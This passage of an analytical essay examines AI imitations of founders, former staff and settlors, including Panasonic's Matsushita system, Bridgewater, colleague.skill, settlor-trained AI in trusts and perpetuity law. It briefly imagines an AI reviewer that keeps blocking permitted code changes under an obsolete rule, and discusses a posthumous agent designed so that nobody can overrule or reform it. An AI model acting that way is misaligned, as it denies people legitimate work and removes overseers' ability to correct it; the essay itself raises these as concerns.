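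Eight people from Panasonic's history office and the PHP Institute, a publisher and research body that Matsushita founded, rated the results on a five-point scale. The average score for factual accuracy rose from 2.70 to 3.90, and the score for resemblance to Matsushita from 3.06 to 4.45. But the resemblance score measured whether replies contained his characteristic wording, which is weak evidence of whether the system would make the same decisions he would have. The developers could test that by removing every trace of a past decision from the archive and asking the system what to do. His withdrawal from large computers in 1964 would be a poor choice because the host model's training data probably included it, but the company's files must contain hundreds of less famous decisions.

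The system originally answered that enthusiasm was the most important thing in management. After the developers told the model to favour statements about respect for people, it gave that as the answer instead. Matsushita may well have believed both, but the new answer partly reflects the developers' choice.

Panasonic now claims less for the system. Its *Outside Director/UTokyo Professor × Group CTO* (2026) says the system is meant to convey Matsushita's philosophy and way of thinking, not to replicate or represent him. As far as is publicly known, the system has not yet changed a business decision. In October 2026, News On Japan's *Panasonic Bets on AI as Data Centers Become New Growth Engine* reported that the company was cutting about 12,000 jobs and selling major businesses. In the slump of 1929, Matsushita had halved production but dismissed no one, putting his workers on half days at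 full pay. Living managers decided on the job cuts despite his example, whether or not anyone consulted the model.

### Dalio's principles

Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, planned software that would apply his written principles to running the firm while he was still in charge. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *The World's Biggest Hedge Fund is Embedding Its Founder's Brain* (Morris, 2016), it would take in test results and staff reviews of one another, assign people to tasks with detailed instructions, and guide hiring, firing and promotion. A major motive was succession, since the software might preserve Dalio's approach after he left.

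Dalio gave up control in 2022, after repeatedly postponing the handover. Schatzker (2023) reports in *Ray Dalio is out at Bridgewater* that five months later, the new management was carrying out the firm's biggest shake-up in four decades. Management capped the size of the main fund, cut about 100 of 1,300 jobs and set up a team to build investment tools with machine learning. In a 2024 *Financial Times* interview, reprinted as Today in the Markets' *Bridgewater’s chief says he has ‘rewired’ world’s largest hedge fund*, the chief executive, Nir Bar Dea, compared his work to giving someone a new brain and a new heart. He said that when he joined, almost all criticism went from senior staff to junior staff, and that it now mostly went the other way.

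This is fairly good evidence that recording a founder's judgments is not enough to keep a firm following them. Dalio had led the firm for 47 years, written down his principles and commissioned software to apply them, yet his successors changed course almost at once. Several years of poor returns before the handover had also given them a strong reason to do so. It is unclear how much of the software the firm ever finished or used, so the case does not show what would happen at a firm that depended on such a system. Some of Dalio's influence has also lasted, since in 2026 Bridgewater still describes its culture as anchored in his philosophy of "radical truth and transparency".

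Dalio now offers the public an AI imitation of himself, called Digital Ray. Fortune (2025) reported that he told followers testers had found it about 95% as good as talking to him about life and work, and about 80% as good on markets, the economy and politics. Dalio published these figures himself, and they don't measure how closely the imitation's answers match his, since it could be almost as good to talk to while giving quite different answers. If the lower score for markets is roughly right, the imitation is weakest on the subject where an investment firm would most want his help.

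### Executives who are still in post

Most executives with AI imitations are alive and still in charge. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, trained an agent on his interviews, public writing and internal messages to help him write drafts. He then opened it to Circle's more than 1,000 employees. They can discuss something with the agent before bringing it to him, he explains in The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Uber employees built a "Dara AI" of their chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, and use it to prepare for high-stakes presentations, according to HRD's *Meta is building an AI Mark Zuckerberg*. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* (2025) mentions executives who use imitations to talk to new employees about company culture.

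These uses let an imitation influence a proposal before the executive hears it. An employee who rehearses with an imitation of the boss may drop the parts the imitation criticises, and the real boss, who might have liked them, never finds out. Nobody has measured how often this happens. People have always guessed what their boss would dislike, though, and a good imitation might correct some wrong guesses.

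Takaya Awata, the founder of the Japanese restaurant group Toridoll, has a "President AI" that staff already use in product development, though he insists that they must reach their own conclusions. In a test, he and the system each answered a question about what customers expect from the group's noodle restaurants. The system's answer was more detailed, and Awata said it covered everything he had left out, according to News On Japan's *Marugame Seimen Introduces President AI*. This may show that the system captures his thinking well, or that people readily accept a fluent extension of their own views, as participants did in the study of agents for planning future care.

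While Awata and Allaire still run their companies, employees can ask them about any answer from the imitations that seems doubtful. If either man left and the firm kept using his imitation, that check would weaken or disappear, and staff could mistake his old opinions for the firm's current policy. This has not been reported at either company. A new chief executive would have strong reason to switch the imitation off, and might feel as Bar Dea did when he said Bridgewater needed its "independence" from Dalio. The firm would be more likely to keep the imitation if the new chief executive drew authority from the old one's name, or if a family trust that owned the firm insisted on it.

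### Former colleagues in China

Models of ordinary staff raised similar questions in China in spring 2026. On 30 March, Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer, published colleague.skill, the software that turns a colleague's messages and documents into instructions for an AI model. He told a Chinese news outlet that he had developed it on a whim in under four hours, according to *Colleague Skill* (Jiang, 2026), a report in the *South China Morning Post*. Its stated purpose was to save people from repetitive work when a colleague quit and left a pile of neglected documents. But its slogan promised "cyber-immortality". The software also offered ready-made personalities for different corporate cultures and copied the colleague's ways of avoiding blame. Many young workers shared it as a dark joke about losing their jobs.

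It collected more than 10,000 stars in five days on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to show approval. Other developers made versions for bosses, academic supervisors and former romantic partners. The package imitating the late admissions adviser Zhang Xuefeng was part of the same craze. Starring a project takes almost no effort, so the number shows interest in the idea but is little guide to how many firms used the software.

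City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026) describes a gaming company in Shandong province that trained an AI system on a human resources specialist's chat logs and work documents when she left, instead of hiring a replacement. The system answers routine questions, drafts meeting invitations and makes spreadsheets. A colleague called it "a bit dumb" and said it could handle only simple instructions. The specialist had agreed to the project and found it "kind of fun".

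We can therefore learn little from the case about entrenched values. The firm kept her routine tasks, and a system that drafts invitations has few chances to apply anyone's judgment. Current models can do much more, so the limit may come from what the firm recorded or how simply it built the system.

Other former employees have had less say. Caixin Global describes a video editor, Li Yao, who found an AI copy of her voice in her old company's advertisements after she resigned. She had not consented. She now spends evenings finding and reporting the advertisements, but new ones replace those that are taken down. Qian and Yu (2026), in *When workers become 'skills'*, argue that people whose experience firms have encoded can rarely revise the result or refuse its use. People who have left a firm could in principle correct such a model, but they usually cannot see it because it runs on their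 former employer's computers.

The law gives former staff some protection. Fu Jian, the director of a Chinese law firm, warned that chat records and work habits count as personal information, and that training an AI on them without proper consent could bring up to seven years in prison. But a former employee would first have to prove that the company had used their data to train a particular model, which is extremely difficult.

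Some workers have taken countermeasures before leaving. Within about a week of colleague.skill spreading, another developer released a tool that rewrites work documents so that they look complete but contain nothing useful to a model. It attracted more than 4 million views, according to Caixin Global. Another tool helps people identify their hardest-to-replace skills, such as critical judgment, and withhold them while handing over standard procedures. If many employees do this, their firms will have the official rules but not the knowledge of when to break them. Models trained on such documents could be more rigid than the people they imitate.

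### How old judgments could become fixed

Suppose an engineer at a bank insists that two people check every change to the payments code, because a mistake once stopped all payments for a day. She leaves, and her team builds the rule into an AI reviewer. Five years later the bank has replaced its payments system and the old danger has gone, but the reviewer still blocks any change that only one person has checked. New staff don't know where the rule came from. Asking for an exception takes an afternoon, and finding a second checker takes ten minutes, so they comply. If the team then retrains the reviewer on those five years of work, the staff's compliance will look like agreement with the rule.

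Firms have already begun to store their staff's experience in AI. A software engineer at a cloud computing company in Seattle told Caixin that their team had encoded its experience in AI skills for reviewing code. The long-term effects are still conjecture, because Anthropic introduced the standard format for such skills only in October 2025, and few can yet have outlived the reasons for their rules. But firms have always had procedures that nobody can explain, and there is no obvious reason why AI would change that. A model of the engineer might make an old rule harder to question than a manual would, because it could generate a plausible new justification each time someone objected.

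People can also defer to a model because they revere the person it represents. In *The Fifth Inheritance* (2026), Annino, a lawyer who has advised wealthy families for more than forty years, imagines a family council twenty years from now. Someone asks what grandmother would have done, the AI model answers, and the room falls silent. Annino thinks the accuracy of the answer matters less than whether anyone feels free to disagree. She bases the scene on long experience with heirs who hesitate to form their own judgment under a founder's influence.

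Evidence of such deference to AI imitations is thin and mixed. The Arizona judge who praised the video of Christopher Pelkey gave weight to a dead man's simulated opinion, but the judge was not an employee and had nothing to lose by ignoring it. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered them meetings with his AI double. He told the *Straits Times* writer that it didn't go well because the students wanted to meet him. People may defer less to a copy when they could meet the original.

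Disagreeing can also become risky for staff if managers judge them by a model's answers. Rob Copeland's book *The Fund* (2023) alleges something like this at Bridgewater under Dalio himself. It portrays managers using Dalio's principles against employees, and says one man's failure to bring in promised bagels led to an investigation and several mock trials. *Ray Dalio slams ‘tragedy’ of a New York Times journalist’s shocking book* (Daniel, 2023) reports that Dalio called the book fiction, Bridgewater called it false and misleading, and Copeland stood by it. Even if Copeland is right, people, not a model, enforced those principles. Nobody has yet documented an employee suffering for disagreeing with an imitation of a dead or departed boss.

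### Founders' influence before AI

Founders shape firms for a long time even without AI. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations tend to keep features from their founding, which later researchers called imprinting. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied this effect in young Silicon Valley technology firms, asking founders how they had meant to choose, motivate and control their employees. In *Labor Pains* (2001), they found that when leaders changed the founders' approach, more employees left, especially the longest-serving, and that this turnover hurt the firms' performance.

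Part of a founder's influence lasts because employees joined on certain terms, and many leave when those terms change. An AI model of the founder could make change harder by giving long-serving employees something to quote against it. But some of the influence would last without a model, so anyone who finds a firm with an AI founder still following the founder's values in 2050 will need to compare it with similar firms that never had such a model.

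Ordinary staff leave imprints too. In *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), Burton and Christine Beckman studied the first people to hold particular jobs in young firms. Later holders whose backgrounds differed from the first person's tended to leave sooner, which suggests that the first person had shaped the job. A model of that person that answers questions about how to do the job could strengthen this effect, and whether it does would be fairly easy to study.

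Managers can also defer to a dead founder from memory alone. Tim Cook has said that Steve Jobs advised him never to ask what Jobs would do at Apple. Jobs had seen Disney become paralysed after Walt Disney's death in 1966, as people kept asking what Walt would have done. This secondhand anecdote is weak evidence about Disney, even though Jobs sat on its board, but it does show that Jobs saw the danger and tried to spare Cook from it. Developers have since put a Steve Jobs "skill" online.

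Dual-class shares offer better evidence about how the value of a founder's control changes over time. They give a founder more votes per share than other investors. A founder who owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each has about 53% of the votes if everyone else's shares have one vote. Supporters argue that this lets founders pursue long-term plans that impatient investors would stop.

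Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar ones that had a single class of shares in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018). Investors valued the dual-class companies more highly when they went public, but on average this premium disappeared within six to nine years. Hyunseob Kim and Roni Michaely also found, in *Sticking Around Too Long?* (2019), that as dual-class companies matured, their profit margins, innovation and labour productivity declined relative to those of single-class companies.

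A likely explanation is that a founder's vision suits the business best near the start, but the founder's votes remain after the business has changed. Most of those founders were alive and could still learn, so advice from an imitation that was never updated after the founder left might lose value faster. This inference has two weaknesses. An imitation that only advises has no votes, so managers can stop using it when it is no longer useful. The studies also measure financial success, and a firm may keep a founder's moral values whether or not they are profitable.

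### The case for keeping the models

Firms lose knowledge when people leave. A founder's papers may record that she refused to sell a factory, but the people who knew why have retired. Annino points out that when a founder dies, families lose context and stories as well as judgment, and that constitutions and mission statements preserve little of this. The developers of the Matsushita system say books and lectures mostly deliver information and don't let employees apply it to the problem in front of them. The startup Sensay plans to sell firms models of departing employees to use as consultants.

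The bank's payments rule shows why this is a reasonable case for keeping knowledge. If the AI reviewer could retrieve the engineer's original report on the failure, a new employee could read the reason for the rule and see that it no longer applied. The archive might otherwise entrench the rule, but here it would help the bank abandon it. To do this, the firm needs her documents and a good search tool. It is less clear what the firm gains from an AI that answers in her voice.

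It is harder for a search tool to keep a company to its original purpose. A company that promised low prices or secure jobs may drift from that promise through a series of convenient decisions, without anyone choosing to abandon it. A model of the founder could make each departure visible. The consulting firm Dentsu Soken is selling a version of this idea. Its sponsored article on Nikkei Business's website (2026) describes a prototype in which executives test decisions against a model of their founder's criteria. They can also have it debate models of specialists in finance, technology and personnel, to see where the founder's values conflict with other aims. The article is a sales pitch and gives no evidence that the prototype improves decisions. Still, one advantage of the debates is that executives may find it easier to overrule the founder's model after hearing it lose an argument to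 the finance model.

An imitation might help people with little power. A junior employee at Panasonic who objected to the job cuts would probably get nowhere with a personal opinion, but could cite the founder's AI system, in which respect for people is the most important thing in management. Managers would then have to explain why their decision departed from that principle. They could also ask the developers to adjust the system's instructions again.

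## Could an AI trained on a dead person run a trust?

Panasonic's managers can ignore the AI imitation of their founder, because no law obliges them to follow it. A trust's terms, however, bind the trustees who hold its money. In 2025 Steve Murphy and David Hirsch, partners at the American law firm McGuireWoods, proposed writing an AI imitation of the settlor, the person who creates the trust, into those terms. They call it settlor-trained AI, a model trained on the settlor's records to guide or make the trust's decisions after the settlor's death.

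In *Could Artificial Intelligence Allow Settlors to Guide and Control Trusts Forever?*, a podcast episode about an article in *Trusts & Estates* magazine, Murphy (2025) lists the training material as emails, texts, social media posts, journals and the settlor's answers to hypothetical scenarios. The scenarios are probably the most useful, because they let a settlor work through decisions her trustees will face, such as whether to pay for a grandchild's third degree. Murphy expects more data to make the simulation more accurate. The tests on living volunteers support this only in part, since their personal records did not help a model predict how they would divide real money, and dividing money is much of a family trustee's job.

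Such an AI would appeal to settlors because trustees could ask it what the settlor wanted. Nobody would have to guess, as the courts did with Beryl Buck's fortune and Joseph Pulitzer's newspaper.

### From adviser to decision-maker

Software cannot legally be a trustee. Most American states accept only individuals and certain organisations, such as banks and trust companies, as trustees. A trustee has to own the trust's property and answer to the beneficiaries in court, and a program can't own anything or be sued.

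Murphy and Hirsch suggest getting around this with a limited liability company, a business whose owners are not personally responsible for its debts. The company becomes the trustee, and its operating agreement (its internal rules) requires the human manager who runs it to follow the model's directions. Some states might not accept an ordinary company of this kind as a trustee. Murphy describes the manager as a safeguard against the model's errors and inventions, but a manager who has to follow directions is not much of a safeguard unless the agreement also sets out when he may refuse. The model is only an adviser if he may refuse whenever he disagrees, but it in effect makes the decisions if he may refuse only when the model's facts are wrong.

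In the most cautious version of the proposal, the model advises a human trustee, a role Murphy calls a "living letter of wishes". The model could also share decisions with human co-trustees, or act as a trust director or protector. A director or protector is not the trustee but has particular powers under the trust's terms, such as approving payments. In the most radical version, the model is the main decision-maker, with little human oversight. Murphy describes no existing trust that works in any of these ways.

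He and Hirsch see several problems, including tax. US estate tax can apply to property that a person gave away but still controlled at death. If using the model counts as the settlor keeping control, a trust she created while alive might be taxed as part of her estate, and her creditors could perhaps claim against it. The danger seems greatest if the model starts running the trust during her lifetime and she can retrain it whenever she dislikes an answer. At a 40% tax rate, a $10 million trust could lose $4 million if she had already used up her exemption.

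Another worry is that if the heirs go to court over a decision, the private messages that trained the model could become part of the record. Murphy also asks whether anyone should be able to control their descendants' lives for ever, and whether this would stop younger generations from becoming independent. Annino, the family lawyer, similarly says that succession has always required one generation to stop making decisions so that the next could learn to make them.

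Murphy advises clients on estate plans, and those who ask about this idea will mostly want to keep control. Their descendants, who would live with the results, usually aren't present. But he and Hirsch acknowledge the difficulty. According to McGuireWoods, their article concludes that a well-structured program could probably be named as a decision-maker, but that whether it should be is a separate question.

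### Can trustees hand over their judgment?

Lloyd Brown, a law lecturer at Swansea University, argues in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that AI cannot run a trust under English law. He was writing about AI in trusts generally, not about AI that imitates settlors. He was answering scholars such as Anselmo Reyes, who thinks AI could become an acceptable trustee with human "protectors" to assist it, and Aleksei Gudkov, who compares AI to a "quasi-person" that could owe duties of loyalty.

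English trustees may appoint agents for many tasks, but Brown points out that the law assumes an agent is a legal person who can bear responsibility. He would therefore let AI do operational work, such as keeping accounts, calculating shares and watching markets, and leave every discretionary decision to people. A trustee who follows a bad recommendation from an AI remains liable.

Brown's argument is weak where it depends on what AI cannot do. In a 1987 case he cites, a man had left 46/80ths of his shares in a Torquay hotel company to his wife and the rest to five other people. When she died, her heir asked for the shares themselves. They came to just over 57% of the company, and a controlling stake is worth more per share than a minority one, so the other five would have ended up with less than their fair portion. The court had the trustees sell all the shares on the open market instead.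 Brown thinks current AI can't make such subtle judgments, but today's models would very likely spot the problem if given the will and the share register.

His point about responsibility is stronger. Trustees who carelessly lose a fund have to repay the loss themselves, which gives them a reason to be careful. Liability gives a model no such reason, because it has nothing to lose. The company in Murphy and Hirsch's scheme can at least be sued, but it may own nothing apart from the trust property, in which case a successful claim against it would be worth little.

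Brown's argument about delegation is strongest when trustees adopt AI on their own initiative. The Trustee Act 2000 gives them no general power to delegate decisions about who gets paid, even to a human agent. A settlor has more freedom, because she can write terms that give the decision to someone other than the trustee from the beginning.

Even so, an English court might not accept a company manager who only carries out a model's directions. In *Turner v Turner* (1983), the trustees had for years signed whatever they were given, without knowing that they had any choice. The judge found that they had never considered the payments, and he treated their decisions as void. A manager who clicks "approve" without reading would be in much the same position. It would be harder to challenge a manager who reads every recommendation and always agrees.

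American law is more accommodating because it allows directed trusts, whose terms let someone else instruct the trustee on certain matters. Erskine (2026), in *The Fiduciary Vacuum*, counts 47 states that allow them. Software would probably have to act through a company here too, since the 2017 model statute that O’Brien uses as a template in *Law Firms as Trust Directors* gives these powers to "a person other than a trustee". But once the company is in place, the trustee is supposed to follow its instructions, so he is no longer at fault for not weighing the decision himself.

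### A family trust with an AI adviser

In *Algorithmic Dead Hands*, Catanzaro (2024) warns that AI could give the dead unprecedented control over property and heirs. He foresees a "Necrocracy", with property that nobody can sell and extreme concentrations of wealth. He urges lawmakers to reconsider their weakening of the rule against perpetuities.

Suppose Helen dies in 2026 and leaves $10 million in trust for her descendants. The trustee is a bank, which may pay income or capital to any of them it chooses, for education, homes or businesses. Before every payment, the bank must consult an AI model trained on Helen and consider its reply. In 2080 her great-grandson Sam asks for $150,000 to leave his insurance job and train as a boatbuilder. The model advises against the payment because Helen expected people to finish what they had started. Without that advice, the bank's trust officer would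 have agreed to it.

Legally, the bank still decides, but the officer has little to gain by overruling the model. If she pays and the boatyard fails, Sam's cousins can accuse her of wasting their money against Helen's advice. If she refuses, she can point to the model's reply. She may therefore follow the advice even though it isn't binding.

The rule against perpetuities restricts the bank's power to choose among Helen's descendants, but it does not cover advice. In *Pulitzer v. Livingston*, an 1896 Maine case, the court explained that the law's policy was against "outstanding titles, estates, or powers" that could still tie up property after the permitted period. A trustee's power to pick who gets the money is one of these powers, and most of Helen's descendants have no fixed share until the bank uses it.

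Under the traditional rule, the bank's power would fail from the start, because the bank might still be choosing among people born long after everyone alive in 2026 had died. A competent lawyer would avoid this by adding a clause that ended the trust in time. Massachusetts uses the uniform rule of 1986, which allows a flat 90 years for gifts that fail the traditional rule. Waggoner (1986), in *The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities*, explains that 90 years is roughly how long a well-drafted clause based on actual lives would last on average.

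Helen's bank could therefore go on choosing until 2116. If it still had that power then, a court would rewrite the terms to fit the limit while staying close to her plan, and someone would probably offer the model's output as evidence of what she had planned. Sam's request comes 36 years before the limit, so the rule can't help him. After 2116, the bank would have no choices about payments left to ask the model about, so descendants alive then would no longer be subject to its advice on them.

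Helen would not gain time by making the model's answers binding. If she gave the power to choose to a company that followed the model, the same time limit would apply, because it attaches to the power, whoever holds it. Keeping the model running for a long time would not extend the limit either, because the old test counts from the death of "an individual then alive", and a model does not qualify as one.

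Other powers are exempt from the limit. The table shows how the state's list of exemptions, Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-904*, applies to decisions that a settlor's model might guide.

| Decision | Does the rule limit it? | What the model could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which descendants to pay | Yes | Who gets money, until 2116 |
| Releasing capital early to someone who already fully owns it | No | When that person gets it |
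| Managing investments | No | Which shares or houses the trust keeps |
| Appointing a trustee | No | Who runs the trust next |
| Passing a gift from one charity to another | No | Which charity keeps an endowment |

The power to appoint a trustee may be the most important of these. If Helen gave it to a company that followed her model, a bank that kept rejecting the model's advice might not be reappointed. That risk could make the model's other advice harder for the bank to ignore, though the power would end when the trust did.

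The details also vary by state. Hawaii State Legislature's *§525-4 Exclusions from statutory rule against perpetuities* exempts a trustee's power to pay out capital before the trust ends, even if the recipient doesn't already own a share. The bank's decision about Sam's $150,000 might therefore fall outside the limit in Hawaii, although the descendants' own interests would still have to vest in time.

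Catanzaro seems to want to restore the old rule, but that would probably leave most of these gaps open. According to the official comment reprinted in *Section 2-904. Exclusions from Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities* (2015), the exemptions partly restate the common law, and the main change is a different exemption, for commercial transactions.

### Where trusts can last for ever

South Dakota doesn't limit how long a trust can last, so if Helen set hers up there, the bank could keep consulting the model and choosing until the money ran out. By 2176 she would probably have hundreds of living descendants, and none of them would have met anyone who knew her. If the operator replaced the host model every five years, it would have done so thirty times by then. Even in states that have a limit, it can be too long to matter much. A bill before the Alaska Legislature in its 1999–2000 session set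 a 1,000-year limit on certain powers to choose who receives property.

English judges originally tied the limit to what a father could know about the people his decisions affected. Helen never formed an opinion of Sam, so a model trained on her can only apply to him what she thought about other people. That would remain true even if, as a supporter of settlor-trained AI might point out, the bank gave the model many facts about Sam, including his school reports, his accounts and his plans for the boatyard.

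Long trusts have also tended to slip out of their settlors' control. In an article reviewed by Jotwell, Jeffrey Pennell and Reid Weisbord describe a "dead hand paradox", in which settlors who try to micromanage are less likely to get what they want. Detailed instructions go out of date, which gives heirs a good reason to ask a court for changes. Helen could keep more control by telling the trustee only to ask the model, because that instruction would not go out of date in the same way.

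### What no perpetuity rule reaches

Helen could get much of this influence without giving the model any legal power, if its replies had the same non-binding status as a letter of wishes. In *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008), an English High Court case, Mr Justice Briggs noted two advantages of such letters. They leave trustees free to respond to events the settlor did not foresee, and they let the settlor explain in confidence family matters that might hurt someone's feelings if they appeared in the trust deed.

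Briggs was considering a letter written at about the same time as the trust, and he left open whether later letters had the same status. Helen's model would in effect produce a new letter for every request, decades after her death, so it is even less clear that its replies count as her wishes. The bank could still read them, along with anything else that seemed useful.

Confidentiality is more troubling. A settlor who writes a letter of wishes chooses what to tell the trustees. A model trained on Helen's texts would also absorb her angry messages about Sam's grandfather, and these might affect its advice even if nobody at the bank had read them. English courts have also let trustees withhold their reasons for discretionary decisions since at least 1851. If Helen's trust were English, Sam might get a refusal and never learn that the bank had consulted a model.

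Charities are a bigger gap in the rule against perpetuities, because they can escape it even when an instruction is binding. Suppose the founder who left money for schools gives her endowment to a schools foundation on condition that it follows her model's advice, and otherwise to the county hospital. If both are charities, the Massachusetts exemption covers the hospital's interest, so the foundation could lose its entire endowment centuries after her death for rejecting one piece of advice. A court might still refuse to enforce the condition on other grounds, for instance because nobody could say what counted as following the model.

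### Trusts that nobody can challenge

Legal limits on a trust do little unless somebody can enforce them. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (2026), the Pace University law professor Bridget Crawford argues that trust law required identifiable beneficiaries mainly so that someone with a legal claim would watch the trustee. The law now also permits trusts for animals, frozen human remains and non-charitable purposes. Crawford thinks it most likely permits a trust that maintains an AI companion forever.

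Unlike a companion, which the trust looks after, a settlor-trained AI helps to run the trust, but a settlor could combine the two arrangements. Helen might set aside a separate fund, with no human beneficiary, to pay for her model's computing and upgrades. Sam can sue the bank over his own trust, but he would probably have no standing to challenge how the other fund's trustee updates the model that advised against him. Crawford is concerned that trusts without beneficiaries give trustees too much discretion, and she proposes more oversight, time limits and caps on the money these trusts can hold.

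Human beneficiaries may not be able to do much either. Silent trusts let a trustee keep beneficiaries from learning about the trust, sometimes for many years. In other arrangements, a proxy deals with the trustee in their place. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford, 2026) describes how both limit what beneficiaries know and how far courts can supervise.

Erskine, a lawyer who advises family businesses, combines these elements in a scenario that he says several American jurisdictions already allow. A trust company runs a permanently silent, directed trust that holds a family business and investments. A director controls the investments and lets an AI system move the money without anyone reviewing each decision. The system then makes a serious mistake. The director owes the family no duty of loyalty, the trust's terms excuse the trust company for following instructions, and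 the family doesn't know that the trust exists.

The scenario depends on all of those features together. Under the 2017 model statute, a director normally owes much the same duties as a trustee in that position, so the family could sue the director in a state that followed the statute closely. Erskine's warning applies mainly to states that let settlors remove those duties, and it is about ordinary investment software. An imitation of the settlor might make matters worse, because a director could defend a bad decision as the one the settlor would have made.

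### An agent that no custodian could overrule

Even in Erskine's scenario, a court that learned of the problem could order the trust company to stop. Hu and Long's Afterlife Delegation Protocol is designed to prevent that by passing the money to a software agent on a decentralised network. Once witnesses have confirmed the death, nobody who runs part of the network can overrule the agent or rewrite its instructions.

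Hu and Long present this as speculative design, a realistic mock-up for studying how people would use such an agent before it exists. An AI system interviews visitors to their website at length about what their agent may do and looks for contradictions, as when someone forbids the agent to hold money but gives it duties that cost money. Visitors can then test the agent in a simulation, for instance with a grieving relative or an impostor, and come back over several weeks to change their instructions.

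Participants often made modest requests. One wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos forever and retouch the bad ones, saying, "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive." The participant who liked the idea of grandchildren sending cryptocurrency to an ancestor also wanted the agent to greet and bless the grandchildren each year at the Qingming festival.

Religion shaped other requests. Buddhist participants faced a conflict because their tradition teaches people to let go, while the agent is meant never to stop. Some resolved it by having the agent give to others and recite sutras, so that the merit would benefit whoever they became in their next life. Christian participants tended to let the agent speak about them but never as them, though they were comfortable with it donating to charity indefinitely. One asked whether the agent could keep repaying people for a wrong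 the participant regretted, and whether that might change what happened to the participant after death.

None of these people asked to run a family business or choose their great-grandchildren's careers, which is mildly reassuring. But Hu and Long report only four early observations and do not say how many people took part, and nobody had to commit any money. People with large estates and strong opinions about their heirs are more likely to hire a lawyer like Murphy, and they might make different requests.

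The design also depends on knowing that someone has died, which software can't establish alone. Hu and Long propose letting anyone report a death, weighing evidence from witnesses and official records, and cancelling the process at any verified sign of life. They accept that some missing people would wrongly be declared dead, and concede that releasing money when someone dies creates a financial incentive to kill them.

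Their main doubt is that if nobody can overrule the agent, nobody can reform its instructions when they begin to harm people. Every earlier way of acting after death relied on living people, who could refuse, as Kafka's friend did. A trustee could use judgment, and a court could soften the terms. "Trust was the safety valve," they write, and an agent that nobody can overrule does not have one.

If Helen had left her $10 million to such an agent, Sam could not appeal to a sympathetic trust officer. He would have to change the agent's answer or persuade his relatives to use whatever shutdown procedure Helen had accepted. A judge might rule that the arrangement was void and that the money belonged to her heirs, but there would be no trustee whom the judge could order to hand it over. This protection would cover only assets the agent held on the network. If Helen's estate included a house, the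 land registry would still need a legal owner, and a court could give that owner orders.

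## Could imitations of the dead slow cultural and moral change?

Helen's trust could affect only her descendants and the money she left them. Imitations of the dead might have a wider effect if many people consulted them, because societies change their views partly when the people who held the old ones die. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth prevails because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, change might slow down if imitations of those opponents kept arguing after their deaths. Morris and Brubaker's worry about stagnation rests on a similar idea, so it matters how much change depends on people dying.

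### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's idea on academic life science. They started with 12,935 star scientists and identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm that compares titles, abstracts and keywords to find the papers closest to each star's recent work, which gave 3,076 small subfields. They matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive and compared how the number of papers changed after each death, excluding the stars' own papers.

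After a star died, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years their extra papers had made up for the loss. Most of the growth came from people who had not been active in the subfield before. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number of little-cited papers did not.

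The stars' control over grants and journals probably doesn't explain much of the increase, because only three of the 452 had sat on the main US government funding panels in their last five years, and only three had edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent person. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure, though this part of the evidence is only correlational.

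Planck was therefore partly right. The newcomers brought new ideas but mostly did not overturn what the star had established. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to sciences with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or particle physics.

An imitation might also discourage newcomers by taking the work they would have done. A post by a cyberpsychologist on the University of Helsinki website describes a student at Concordia University in Canada who emailed a question to his art history lecturer in 2021 and got no reply. The lecturer had died about two years earlier, and the university was still using his recordings to teach the course. The post suggests that an AI trained on a famous academic's work could compete with young lecturers, which could keep outdated ideas dominant. One recorded course is weak evidence that this will happen, but a university short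 of money would have an obvious reason to try such an AI.

### How public opinion changes

Survey researchers distinguish two ways a society's average opinion can shift. People may change their minds, or older people may die and younger people with other views take their place, which is called cohort replacement. Imitations of the dead would interfere most directly with cohort replacement.

Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, analysed 283 attitudes, behaviours and identities in the US General Social Survey from 1972 to 2018. He compared how much a person's year of birth and the year of the survey helped to predict each one. Year of birth helped more for 195 of them, or 69%. Hout measured the strength of prediction, so 69% is not the share of change caused by younger generations replacing older ones. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people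 do* compared the amounts of change on eight questions. Demographic shifts had a larger effect than people changing their minds on six of them, and about twice the effect on average.

Those studies used survey data from different people each time. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used a part of the same survey in which the same people answered the same questions three times between 2006 and 2014. If someone changed their mind, their second answer should predict the third better than their first answer does. If they only wavered or misread the question, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

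One survey question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about half of those people (129) would still have given the new answer again. 147 did, so only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change. Across 183 items, 40% showed no evidence of lasting change, and most of the others showed it in less than 1% of people. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied a different method to more than 500 questions and found even stronger evidence of settled opinions.

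This seems to favour Planck, but the 2020 method cannot detect a shift that moves everybody in the same direction at once. Small changes between interviews could also add up over decades.

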